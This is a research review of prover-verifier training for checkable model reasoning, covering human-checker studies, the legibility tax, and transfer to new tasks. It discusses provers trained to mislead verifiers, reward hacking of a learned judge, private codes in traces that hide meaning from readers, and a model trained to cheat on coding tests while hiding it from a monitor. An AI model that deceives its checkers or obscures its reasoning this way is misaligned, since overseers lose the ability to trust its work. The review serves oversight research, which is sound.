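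Training was similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. Outside that range, it failed in two ways.

With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover solved fewer problems and wrote badly. When asked about Shawna's father, one such prover repeatedly offered to "define some useful concepts", converted ages into dollars, and answered 385. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this limited may be unable to check any solution, however good.

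When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this is because a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. Another possible explanation, based on the theory, is that the prover has no reason to explain an answer that the verifier can work out alone. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

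Some of this may be an artifact of the settings. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the verifier with one thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, then reused that mix for the other verifier sizes. Even if the range is right for school arithmetic, it is little help in placing human readers, because it is measured in pretraining compute, which doesn't apply to people.

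### When the verifier's score is the only reward

Much ordinary training rewards a model for scoring well with a learned judge. Kirchner and colleagues also tried this, without assigning the prover a role or rewarding it for being right. They call it "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. The prover's accuracy eventually collapsed. They let each round run until fewer than a fifth of its answers were right, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data.

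The collapse generally came later with each round, and some verifiers eventually withstood 8,000 steps. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds to reach that point. The improvement carried over only in some cases when a prover attacked these verifiers using one of the other two rewards. A small pilot study found no clear gain for human readers.

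This experiment bears directly on new tasks without an answer key, where the verifier's score is the only reward available. A verifier trained on arithmetic would then have to avoid being fooled by a prover trained to maximise that score, on a subject where the verifier has never seen a labelled mistake.

### Learning the style instead of the mathematics

After the initial round, most of the verifier's correct examples come from the prover in its helpful role, and most of its incorrect examples come from the prover in its misleading role. Suppose 95% of helpful solutions are right, 95% of misleading ones are wrong, and only the helpful ones open with "We start by". A verifier that checked only for those opening words would be right 95% of the time, and the next prover would learn from it to open with them.

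Kirchner and colleagues found that this danger was real. Every 400 steps, they trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution, and measured how often it ranked a random helpful text above a random misleading one. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The score was close to 1 by the end of the first round. With the main reward, it fell over the following rounds and stayed near 0.5 throughout the last one.

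With the reward that puts correctness first, the two roles remained easy to tell apart in every round. The flat penalty of −2 pushes the misleading prover to give wrong answers right away, but it becomes convincing only slowly. Kirchner and colleagues think that each role quickly settles into its own style, after which the verifier learns nothing about correctness from its solutions. Consistent with this, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell between the first and third rounds and began to rise only from the fifth.

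So the reward that departs from the theory did better because it kept the right and wrong solutions looking alike. This is encouraging for carry-over, since a verifier that cannot rely on style is more likely to check the working. However, a very small model's failure to tell the roles apart rules out only the crudest cues, and a larger verifier could be using subtler ones.

### The legibility tax

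Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate than training it only on answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover at 60%, against 80% for the model trained only on answers. OpenAI describes the same result as half the improvement from training on answers alone, which implies a starting accuracy of about 40%.

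Training for clarity may not explain all of that gap. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same weights were learning to give wrong answers in the misleading role. The comparison is also a little unfair to the model trained on answers. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped training it earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. Most importantly, their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text, whereas a person solving a hard problem can try several methods before writing up a clean solution.

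A milder requirement can avoid the loss of accuracy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small open models on puzzles with computable answers. Training on answers alone made the reasoning less self-sufficient on 17 of 40 tasks. They then added a second reward, for which a separate model read the reasoning with the stated answer deleted, once with the question and once without it. The model being trained earned an extra point if both readings led to the same answer. Its reasoning became more self-sufficient, and its accuracy was about the same as with training on answers alone. The gain held in a stricter test that also deleted any restatement of the question, so the model had not simply learned to copy the question into its reasoning.

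On eight tasks where reasoning had been especially poor, Yu and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate 512 explanations by a stronger model before the reinforcement learning. After the reinforcement learning, about 75% of its reasoning was self-sufficient, compared with less than 10% without the explanations, and its accuracy was higher too. The model also learned how to solve the puzzles from the explanations, which may account for much of the gain in accuracy.

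The checker was a strong model, GPT-4o mini, and the setup included no prover meant to fool it. Reasoning that leads clearly to an answer earns the extra point even if the answer is wrong. The results show that a model can spell out its reasoning without losing accuracy, but a weak checker must also be able to catch the errors.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way it can and training another to turn the rough working into a readable proof. This would protect accuracy, and they thought it might also be safer, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could teach it to hide its intentions.

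Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a *solver* only for correct answers, then freeze it. A *translator* takes the problem and the solver's working and writes the solution that the verifier receives. They add a condition to the translator's helpful role, which they call faithfulness. The translation must end in the same answer as the solver's working. This is much narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness, since only the answers have to match. In the misleading role, the translator also gets the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

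Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept the translation whenever the solver is right, but the solver no longer has to get every answer right. They prove a matching version of the equilibrium theorem.

A faithful translator must also write up the solver's mistakes, but the reward favors making those wrong proofs slightly more convincing than average. When the solver is wrong, a translation that the verifier rates above its group's average gets a negative reward, which ought to discourage polished proofs of wrong answers, but a translation at or below the average gets a flat −2. Kim and Lee rescale the scores in each group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so with four translations in a group, no score can exceed about 1.7. Even the most convincing proof of a wrong answer is therefore penalized less than one rated at or below average.

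Kim and Lee used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2 family of 2024 as verifier. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems and tested on 1,024 others from the same collection. Llama 2 solved 9.6% of the test problems before training. After training, the solver reached 57.0%, and the solver with its translator reached 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original method, with a single prover, reached 22.3%. On a separate test set, 99.8% of the translations kept the solver's answer.

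That last figure probably exaggerates the tax. Kim and Lee's prover kept about a quarter of the solver's improvement, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' prover kept half. Kim and Lee changed the learning algorithm, the verifier's loss, the prompts and the reward scaling, and they gave the misleading prover the correct answer. They stopped after four rounds, when the misleading prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They note that their single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of the loss.

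The 56.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a translator that copies the solver's answer matches the solver's accuracy. The more important question is whether the translator's text is easier to check, and Kim and Lee offer only sample solutions as evidence. They ran no tests with people. In one sample, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver clearly shows both steps, 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states the 42, works out the 126, and writes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The misleading translator gives the same two numbers in almost the same words but answers 126.

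The translator dropped the line of the solver's working that distinguishes the right solution from the wrong one. A verifier that can add 42 and 126 doesn't need that line, and neither would most people. On a harder problem, a reader who couldn't supply the missing step would have no basis for judging the solution. Kim and Lee say that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. This example shows that training can reward a translation for leaving out the step a reader needs, but not how often the translations lost a necessary step.

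### Related training, and tests on new subjects

Several other projects train a writer and a checker together, but mostly to make the writer more accurate. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model marks short stretches of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning as sound or unsound. The larger model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. *RL Tango* (2025) pairs two 7-billion-parameter models, and the checker starts out worse at mathematics than the writer. The writer averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests when trained with the checker's feedback, compared with 37.0% when trained on answers alone.

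These gains are the opposite of a legibility tax, so using feedback from a weaker checker does not in itself make a model less accurate. However, neither method includes a prover trained to mislead the checker, and a more accurate solution is not necessarily easier to check.

*RL Tango* trained its models only on mathematics, yet their average accuracy on logic, code, common-sense and table-reading questions rose from 57.6% to 61.1%. A side experiment on a toy task, joining the last letters of words, shows the risk of using a checker that does not learn. The frozen checker gave the writer mistaken feedback, and the writer ended up performing worse than one trained with no checker.

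Two other projects also use a misleading writer, but to improve the checker. *SPC* (2025) does this without human labels. A model tries several times to finish a solution from an original step and from an altered version of it. The altered step counts as wrong if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a checker on mathematics against a model that plants errors in correct steps, then uses the checker to guide other models as they solve problems. On university science questions, which were not in the checker's training, one large open model scored 64.0% with this checker and 62.3% with the best rival method. Adversarial training of a checker can therefore carry over to a neighbouring subject, though the gain here was small.

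*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) applied prover-verifier training beyond school mathematics, to deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure and to checking computer code. Applying the method to new subjects is different from training a prover on one subject and testing it on another.

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) comes closest to testing whether a translator's training transfers to new tasks. It trains a teacher model, which is given each problem and its solution, to write explanations that a student model can learn from. The premise is that explaining a known solution depends less on the subject than finding one does. Without further training, the teacher then explained a new kind of puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Students that learned from these explanations did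 better than models trained directly on the puzzle with reinforcement learning. But the teacher always started from a correct solution, and the students were learning from its explanations rather than checking them, so the experiment did not test whether a reader would catch a wrong solution.

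## The experiment with human checkers on school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have trained a prover against a small verifier and then asked people to check its solutions. They ran a pilot with 10 checkers and later a main study with 75. The main study supports their claim that people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds of training. Their claim that people increasingly miss the misleading prover's errors is based on the pilot, which is much weaker evidence.

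### How the main study worked

Kirchner and colleagues took solutions from the prover in its helpful role at the end of each round of the main training run. For comparison, they added solutions from the starting model and from a model trained only for correct answers, which they sampled after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The problems were school word problems from the dataset's test portion.

For each model and problem, they tried to collect one correct and one incorrect solution. In each round, they left out about a third of the problems because all 128 attempts were correct or all were incorrect. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time has a 28% chance of solving it in all 128 attempts, but at 97% the chance is only 2%. So the rule mostly removed problems that a model nearly always or nearly never solved.

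The 75 paid checkers received solutions at random, with a balance of correct and incorrect ones from each model. They had 45 seconds per solution to click "true" or "false", without a calculator or scratch paper. They were told to judge the whole solution, overlook clumsy language, and guess if time ran out. They never learned whether they had judged correctly, and their pay depended only on finishing the tasks. Nobody worked for more than four hours, a limit meant to prevent learning and fatigue. The study collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person.

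In one sample task, the weights of several animals depend on the weight of a pink frog, and the goal is to find the weight of a container holding one of each. The proposed solution reaches the correct answer, 260 pounds, but it contains the statement "the pink frog is a green toad" and ends with a chain of additions several lines long. A checker had to read all this, decide that the statement was only bad wording, and follow the addition in their head.

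Kirchner and colleagues excluded four checkers whose performance was indistinguishable from chance. Excluding them should raise every average slightly without favouring any one model. If the other 71 people were right 80% of the time, including four who guessed would lower the average to 78.4%.

### What the main study found

Kirchner and colleagues plot the human accuracies and times without printing the numbers, so the table uses their written descriptions of the results. The model accuracies are estimates based on OpenAI's summary and on figures from Kim and Lee.

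| Source of the solutions | Model's own accuracy (estimate) | Human accuracy | Time to a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | High | Short |
| Model trained only for correct answers | 80% | Noticeably lower | Noticeably longer |
| Helpful prover, early rounds | Below 60% | Below the last round | Longer than in the last round |
| Helpful prover, last round | 60% | Level with the starting model | Shorter than in early rounds |

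OpenAI states in words one human result, that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Half of the solutions were wrong, so someone guessing would err half the time. If the checkers did no worse than guessing on the highly optimised solutions, they erred on at most a little over a quarter of the less optimised ones.

Training only for correct answers did the most harm on problems the model could not reliably solve, which are also the ones users most need to check.

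The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round and ended level with the starting model's, so in the early rounds they must have been harder to judge than the starting model's. Since every round starts from that same model, training against an early verifier made the solutions less legible, but training against a late one did not. OpenAI introduces the result by saying that the training made text easier for people to evaluate, which is true only compared with earlier rounds or with the model trained solely for correct answers. Its later statement that the method maintained people's ability to assess solutions fits the data better.

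The number of judgements is a strength of the study. If it compared eight sets of solutions, each set received about 2,000 judgements, enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within about two percentage points. The actual margin is somewhat wider because judgements by the same person are not independent. But even with more judgements, the study could not measure how much the result would vary if the models were trained again, because all the rounds come from one training run with one size of verifier.

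### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Human accuracy counts both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones as mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues do not report the two separately for people, so we don't know how often people accepted wrong solutions. The improvement over the rounds could come entirely from people accepting more of the correct solutions.

The checkers were also asked to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the only correctness labels that Kirchner and colleagues describe depend on the final answer. Someone who rejected the garbled solution about Shawna's father would have been following the instructions but marked wrong, because its final answer, 45, is correct. Some of the extra errors recorded on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers may have been reasonable rejections like this.

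Higher human accuracy also doesn't mean that a user ends up with fewer wrong answers. Suppose people misjudge 15% of the helpful prover's solutions and 28% of those from the model trained only for correct answers, and that these invented rates are the same for right and wrong solutions. Out of 100 solutions, the helpful prover gets about 60 right, and a person would accept 51 of those and 6 wrong ones, so about 11% of the accepted solutions would be wrong. The other model gets about 80 right, and a person would accept 58 of those and 6 wrong ones, so about 9% would be wrong. For somebody who only wants answers to school problems, the less legible model would be better. Legibility matters more when nobody knows how often the model is right, or when it may be trying to mislead.

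Only the pilot tested how people cope with solutions written to deceive them. In the main study, the incorrect solutions were mistakes that the prover made in its helpful role, and the reward had penalised the most convincing of these most heavily.

### The pilot with misleading solutions

In the pilot, 10 checkers judged solutions from the misleading prover, with a one-minute limit instead of 45 seconds. They labelled a comparatively high share correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. The abstract reports this decline next to the improvement for the helpful prover, as if the two were equally well established. In the body and the appendix, Kirchner and colleagues state that the pilot had design flaws.

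The main flaw is that the checkers judged the solutions in order, with all those from the initial round first, then those from the next, and so on over about a month. Changes in the solutions therefore coincided with any changes in the checkers. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the checkers' learning or fatigue affected the data, and these would have opposite effects on the trend.

General learning from practice cannot explain the decline in the checkers' accuracy, but fatigue or boredom can. Suppose accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. If practice alone would have raised it by 5 points, the later solutions lowered it by 15 points, and the pilot understates how much more deceptive they had become. If fatigue or boredom alone would have lowered it by 10 points, the later solutions were no harder to check than the earlier ones.

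Learning could also have made the later solutions harder for these ten people to check than for someone who hadn't seen the early ones. A checker who had got used to looking for rambling and obvious mistakes in the early solutions might miss one bad division in a neat solution.

GPT-4's ratings, which do not depend on human patience, give some independent support for the decline because they also suggest that the flaws became more isolated. But the sample solutions vary in how convincing they are. In one from the third round, Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28, and each tree gives 75 logs. The solution counts 11 days in November, ignores December and January, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67. It concludes that he needs 17 trees, when the right answer is 8. The verifier gave this solution a high score, but most adults would reject it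 within seconds.

The human results for two variations on the training also come from the pilot. When the verifier's score was the prover's only reward, people did not get better at judging solutions over three rounds, but in this design fatigue could have cancelled out an improvement. The same caution applies to people's accuracy when the verifier was as large as the prover.

### Whether legibility carried over to people

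Kirchner and colleagues conclude that legibility to small models seems to transfer to people, which they say surprised them. Much of the evidence also fits a more modest explanation, that checkability training may have taught the prover little about readers and only done less damage to a style that was already readable. The starting model had trained on mathematics written by people, including some of the dataset's own training problems, and its solutions were easy to judge.

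One reply concerns the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In its usual form, this subtracts

β × ln(p_trained / p_start)

from the reward for each solution, where the two probabilities are those that the trained model and the starting model give to the text. If the trained model is a thousand times likelier to write a certain solution, the penalty is 6.9β. Kirchner and colleagues used the same small β in all their training runs. The model trained only for correct answers became unintelligible in spite of it, so the penalty cannot by itself have kept the helpful prover readable.

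This answers the simplest version of the objection, but not every version. The two models could still have drifted by different amounts under the same β, because one reward depended only on whether the answer was right and the other on the verifier's scores. Kirchner and colleagues do not report how far each model drifted from its starting point.

The comparison between rounds is better evidence than the comparison with the starting model. Each round used the same starting model, prompt and penalty. The later rounds ran for more steps, which gave the prover more opportunity to drift, yet people found the resulting solutions easier to judge. Unless the trend is an accident of that one training run, something about the later verifiers made a difference. The comparison with the starting model mixes the effects of training and prompting, because the starting model saw two worked examples and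 a request to show all its work, while the helpful prover's prompt asked it to maximise the user's understanding.

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training from a model without the extra mathematical practice, and the training followed a similar course. They report no human judgements of this model's solutions, so it remains open whether the modest account would hold if the starting model had seen less human mathematics.

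The gap between the helpful prover and the model trained only for correct answers is harder to interpret, because the second model was also much more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues did not compare the two at equal accuracy. If correctness training had stopped early, after half the gain in accuracy, that model might have been nearly as easy to check as the helpful prover. The results across rounds partly address this concern. The helpful prover became both more accurate and more legible, so in that range greater accuracy did not have to make the solutions harder to judge.

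Much of the gap could be due to length. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed, a person gets through 180 words in 45 seconds, with no time left to think. For the problem about Shawna's father, the starting model wrote about 20 words and the helpful prover of the fifth round about 70. The model trained only for correct answers wrote longer and longer solutions, and by 8,000 steps they were reaching the researchers' maximum length. The later of its two samples comes from 1,000 steps before that. Checkers who could not finish reading had to guess, so the study doesn't show whether the text was confusing or merely too long. That distinction matters for predicting how well people could check a proof that takes an hour to read, even if it is clearly written.

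The purpose of the tight time limit is to put people at a disadvantage to the prover, somewhat like the small verifier's, since most adults can redo school arithmetic if they have time. But a person judging an advanced proof may lack knowledge rather than time, and a clear layout helps less with a lack of knowledge.

Even in a hurry, people may judge a school problem partly by working it out. The instructions said they did not need to, but the study never showed people the answer alone, so we can't tell how much the written solutions helped. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, showing 19 undergraduates ordinary models' answers to competition problems, sometimes with the working and sometimes without. The working gave these students no visible help. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without it and 80.9% with it. Each figure is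 based on 152 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance.

Three language models judged the same answers without room to reason first, and their accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the working. Part of that gain comes from the design, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many answers that a model had misjudged without the working. When the models saw only the answer but could reason briefly before judging it, they reached 85.0%. Written working seems to help a checker that has not done the reasoning itself. A small verifier usually has not, but a person checking school mathematics often has, so a solution can become much more useful to the verifier without becoming more useful to the person.

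On balance, the main study shows that a prover trained against a small verifier can become more accurate while its solutions stay about as easy for hurried people to judge as the starting model's. Better verifiers probably contributed, given the trend over the rounds. There is no evidence that the training made the prover's solutions more legible to people than they were at the start.

### Later studies with human readers

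As of December 2026, no published study seems to have repeated the human experiment. Kim and Lee, whose method is closest to the original, list human evaluation as future work. Zhu and colleagues cite both Kim and Lee and the original paper for the claim that prover-verifier training produces reasoning whose legibility transfers to people, but only the original paper tested it with people.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* gives some support to the claim that training on answers alone harms legibility, though its legibility scores came from an AI rater. Such training lowered the scores by 2.1 points, which is a small drop given that another method in the same comparison averaged 94.1. The drop is also weak evidence about whether a person would catch an error.

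Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed how models present solutions by prompting them rather than by training a prover against a verifier. The models divided their working into self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and partial result, and readers could click on a statement to see which earlier ones it depended on. Readers rated this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary working, and the models solved the problems about as well as before. The ratings don't show whether the format helped readers find more errors.

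*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) measured how accurately people verified reasoning containing nine kinds of error. People were more accurate with interactive formats than with plain text for most kinds, but the differences were not statistically significant for any individual kind. Both projects suggest that the way a solution is presented affects its readers, but neither can show whether training with a small verifier would lead a model to find a good presentation by itself.

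### What Kirchner and colleagues say about other subjects

Kirchner and colleagues trained on one dataset and did not test whether legibility carries over to other subjects. They describe the dataset as relatively easy, with fairly standardised solutions. That probably helped both the verifier and the human checkers, since both can learn what a normal solution to a school problem looks like and notice departures from it.

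The researchers would like to extend the method to harder mathematics, to code, and to less clear-cut material such as people's preferences between answers. They think it applies wherever the set of possible final answers is finite and someone can label them. Where labels are too hard or expensive to collect, they hope legibility will generalise, and they expect training on diverse subjects to help.

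They give little argument for that expectation beyond citing earlier OpenAI research on training strong models with weak supervision. One possible reason is that training a prover to satisfy verifiers on arithmetic, code, physics and law would most consistently reward habits useful in all four, and those habits are the most likely to help with a fifth subject. But a large model could instead learn a separate style for each subject and have none that suits a new one. An experiment with a single dataset cannot show which would happen.

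Kirchner and colleagues also point out that some correct judgements are hard to justify in words, a limit that more varied training would not remove. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face, but few could write an explanation that would let a stranger check the identification.

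## Experiments on tasks outside the training set

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a prover against a small verifier on one subject and then tests whether people or models can check its solutions on another. The closest evidence comes from training methods with related aims. Some reward a model when its output can be predicted from its reasoning trace, and others teach it to state what influenced its answer. Tests of these methods on new material range from an unfamiliar hint in a familiar exam to a different exam.

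### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

Anwar and colleagues ran the most useful of these tests. They argue that ordinary training shapes a trace only to help the model earn its reward, so the trace may leave out details that matter only to a reader. Their method rewards the model for traces that carry information about the output beyond what the question reveals, a quantity called the *conditional mutual information* between trace and output.

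For each question *x*, the model writes a group of *n* traces, each followed by an output. The same model, held fixed for the purpose, then calculates how probable each output would have been after every trace in the group. Trace z_i, which led to output o_i, earns

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ln p(o_i | x, z_i) − ln((1/n) Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k))],

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

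Suppose the model writes two traces for a multiple-choice question. In the first, it argues for B and then answers B. That answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other one, so the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If B had been just as likely after the other trace, the reward would have been zero, because the first trace would have given no extra information about the answer. Within each group, all rewards above the 75th percentile count as equal, so training focuses on the least informative traces.

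The reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If B is wrong, the trace still earns 0.47, just as Yu and colleagues' extra point could go to reasoning that led clearly to a wrong answer. The study tests the habit of putting into the trace whatever determines the answer. Checkable reasoning depends on this habit, since a reader cannot find a flaw in a step that the trace leaves out. The study does not directly test whether training against a fixed verifier carries over, because no verifier, monitor or answer key supplies any part of the reward.

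The formula also has a loophole. A model could open its trace with "Well" whenever it was about to answer B and with "So" whenever it was about to answer C. The trace would then predict the output perfectly for the model and tell a human reader nothing. To discourage such private codes, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in what the model outputs after any given trace. Suppose that a certain trace beginning with "Well" used to lead to B or C equally often, and after training leads to B 90% of the time. The penalty uses a measure called the χ² divergence, which here comes to

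(0.9 − 0.5)²/0.5 + (0.1 − 0.5)²/0.5 = 0.64.

An average this high over all traces would exceed the tighter of the two budgets in the transfer test, 0.5, but not the looser one, 1. Private codes are therefore harder to use but still possible. The model can still change which traces it writes, as long as each trace keeps roughly the same meaning.

When Anwar and colleagues removed the penalty from training on science questions, the average trace grew from 515 to 1,931 tokens, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, and an AI judge rated the traces as less informative.

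### From science questions to other exams

To test transfer, Anwar and colleagues first deliberately degraded the reasoning traces of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by training it for 200 steps to reach correct answers with shorter traces. They then applied their own reward to repair the traces. Both stages used graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They tested the model on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and on two sets not used in training, the academic exam MMLU-Pro and the school mathematics competition AIME.

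An AI judge gave each trace a single score from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. "Loss recovered" is the share of the drop in this score that the repair reversed. The gain in points can be calculated from the other columns. All figures are for the looser budget.

| Test questions | Original score | After shortening | Loss recovered | Gain in points | Shortening kept |
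|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 0.18 | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 0.04 | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 0.06 | 72.5% |

Measured as a percentage of the loss recovered, the benefit carries over to both new exams but is smaller. The pattern is less clear in points. MMLU-Pro scores had fallen little to begin with, so recovering 42.4% of the loss is a gain of only 0.04 on a four-point scale, smaller than the gain on AIME. The AIME result is based on only 60 problems, and the standard error of its average score is about 0.08. Comparing the same problems before and after the repair would be more precise, but the gain is still small. The GPQA figure is more reliable, and three different AI judges put the gain at 0.18 to 0.19 points, though some of the Diamond questions may also have been used in training.

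The design also makes transfer easier than it would be for a new skill, because the model only has to regain a habit it had 200 steps earlier. Shortening the traces on science questions had already made traces worse on the other two exams. The repair may have spread the same way, by undoing a single general change of style.

Traces for one MMLU-Pro question, which offers ten statements about neural networks, illustrate what the scores measured. The shortened trace contains only a remark that many of the statements are false and the answer H, which is correct. After the repair, the model still answers H, but it goes through the statements one by one and explains why it rejects several of them, so a reader can check those reasons.

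On one AIME problem, by contrast, the repair mainly improved the mathematics. Part of the problem is to count the values of *x* strictly between 0 and 2π that make sin(7π sin 5x) equal to zero. These include the values at which sin 5x = 0. The shortened trace counts ten of those, but only nine lie inside the interval, from π/5 to 9π/5, so it reaches 150 instead of the correct answer, 149. The repaired trace counts nine and reaches 149. The shortened trace was already clear enough for a careful reader to find the mistake. The repair also raised accuracy across AIME from 58.8% to 64.2%, though the original model had scored 77.9%. Since the repair did not lower accuracy, there was no legibility tax, but some of the better scores for traces may simply reflect better reasoning.

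### Length and copied answers

Longer traces have more room for the reasoning a judge checks for, so Anwar and colleagues trained comparison models with a reward for every token in the trace. In the experiment with shortened traces, this crude reward was competitive with their method. This is a serious limitation because they tested the method on other exams only in that experiment. The transfer result may show little more than that a habit of writing longer traces carries over from one exam to another.

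Length does not fully explain the change in scores on GPQA. Among traces of 202 to 442 tokens, the average score rose from 3.40 before the repair to 3.50 after it. Anwar and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in five other settings, but not on MMLU-Pro or AIME, where it would have been most informative about transfer.

The reward for length failed in other settings. One experiment started with a small model trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor. It cheated by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Before training with the information reward, a monitor that read only the trace caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward, the monitor caught 37.4% and falsely flagged 3.9% of the honest programs. A model trained for length wrote traces of almost the same average length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. The test problems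 were held out from the same collection as the training problems, so the result supports the method but does not show whether it works on new subjects.

The model could also take a shortcut by copying its final answer into the trace, which would make the output easy to predict without explaining anything. In the experiments on shortened traces and on safety, at most 15.2% of the traces or partial traces contained a copy. Among traces without one, the repaired model still scored higher than the shortened one, with 3.66 against 3.49 on GPQA, 3.90 against 3.87 on MMLU-Pro and 3.68 against 3.63 on AIME. But on these exams, a trace counted as a copy only if it contained the complete final response. This control is weak for multiple-choice questions, because a trace that ended by naming option H in its own words would not be counted.

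The reward gives the model little incentive to copy the answer. When Anwar and colleagues replaced the reasoning on 50 science questions with just the answer, the reward rose by less than 3%. Keeping the reasoning and adding the answer at the end earned slightly more than the answer alone. When they put the answer after reasoning from an unrelated question, the reward fell below zero, even if they repeated the answer five times.

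### Readers that took no part in training

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether their reward makes traces more useful to safety monitors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each of three collections of harmful requests, then tested it on held-out requests from the same collection, so the test tasks were similar to the training tasks. Two AI monitors that had played no part in training read unfinished traces and predicted whether the eventual answer would be safe.

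Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe answers and on unsafe ones, so guessing gives 50%. For the stronger monitor, it rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on HarmBench, from 68.1% to 73.4% on StrongREJECT and from 64.5% to 69.8% on SORRY-Bench. The traces became shorter on all three, and a reward for length gave no such benefit. One reason for the improvement is that fewer traces were misleading. Among unfinished HarmBench traces that led to a safe answer, the share announcing a plan to comply with the harmful request fell from 68.8% to 23.6%.

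No reader supplied the reward, so the model had no particular reader's blind spots to exploit. This may be why other readers benefited. But all the judges and monitors in the study were machines, so the results do not show whether a person would have predicted the answers better, let alone caught more errors in them.

A more direct approach is to reward the model whenever a monitor reads its trace correctly, which is much closer to training against a fixed verifier. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in 2025. Anwar and colleagues describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, perhaps because right-or-wrong feedback gives the model little guidance on how to change its trace. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier gives graded scores, from which a model can at least learn which of its solutions was more convincing. Leaving the trace out of the reward is not a safe alternative either. *Output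 Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that pressure on outputs alone can make traces less informative.

### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Research on honest explanations has produced more tests on held-out material. A typical experiment adds a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model answers A with the remark and B without it, the remark changed the answer, and an honest reasoning trace should mention it. Researchers can make this check by running the question both ways, even if they don't have the correct answer.

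An early method trained models to ignore cues. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, collected GPT-3.5's reasoning on questions without a suggested answer, then trained it to give the same reasoning when a user suggested one. They tested the model on question sets and eight other sources of bias that were not used in training. On the new question sets, a user's suggestion made the original model choose the suggested wrong answer 23 percentage points more often than it would have by chance. Training reduced this to 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own answers to questions without suggestions.

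The eight unfamiliar biases were harder to reduce. Their average effect fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control, and the results varied widely. Training reduced the effect of a wrongly labelled example in the prompt from 36 points to 10. But when the model had to compare two texts, their order still changed its verdict about half the time. Chua and colleagues think this bias was hard to remove because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore.

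Chua and colleagues trained their model on dozens of paraphrases of the user's suggestion, which reduced the average effect of the unfamiliar biases by 37%. With only one wording, the reduction was 20%. This gives some support to the hope that diverse training carries over further, although they varied only the phrasing of one kind of cue, not the subject. Training a model to ignore a cue also does not teach it to explain its reasoning.

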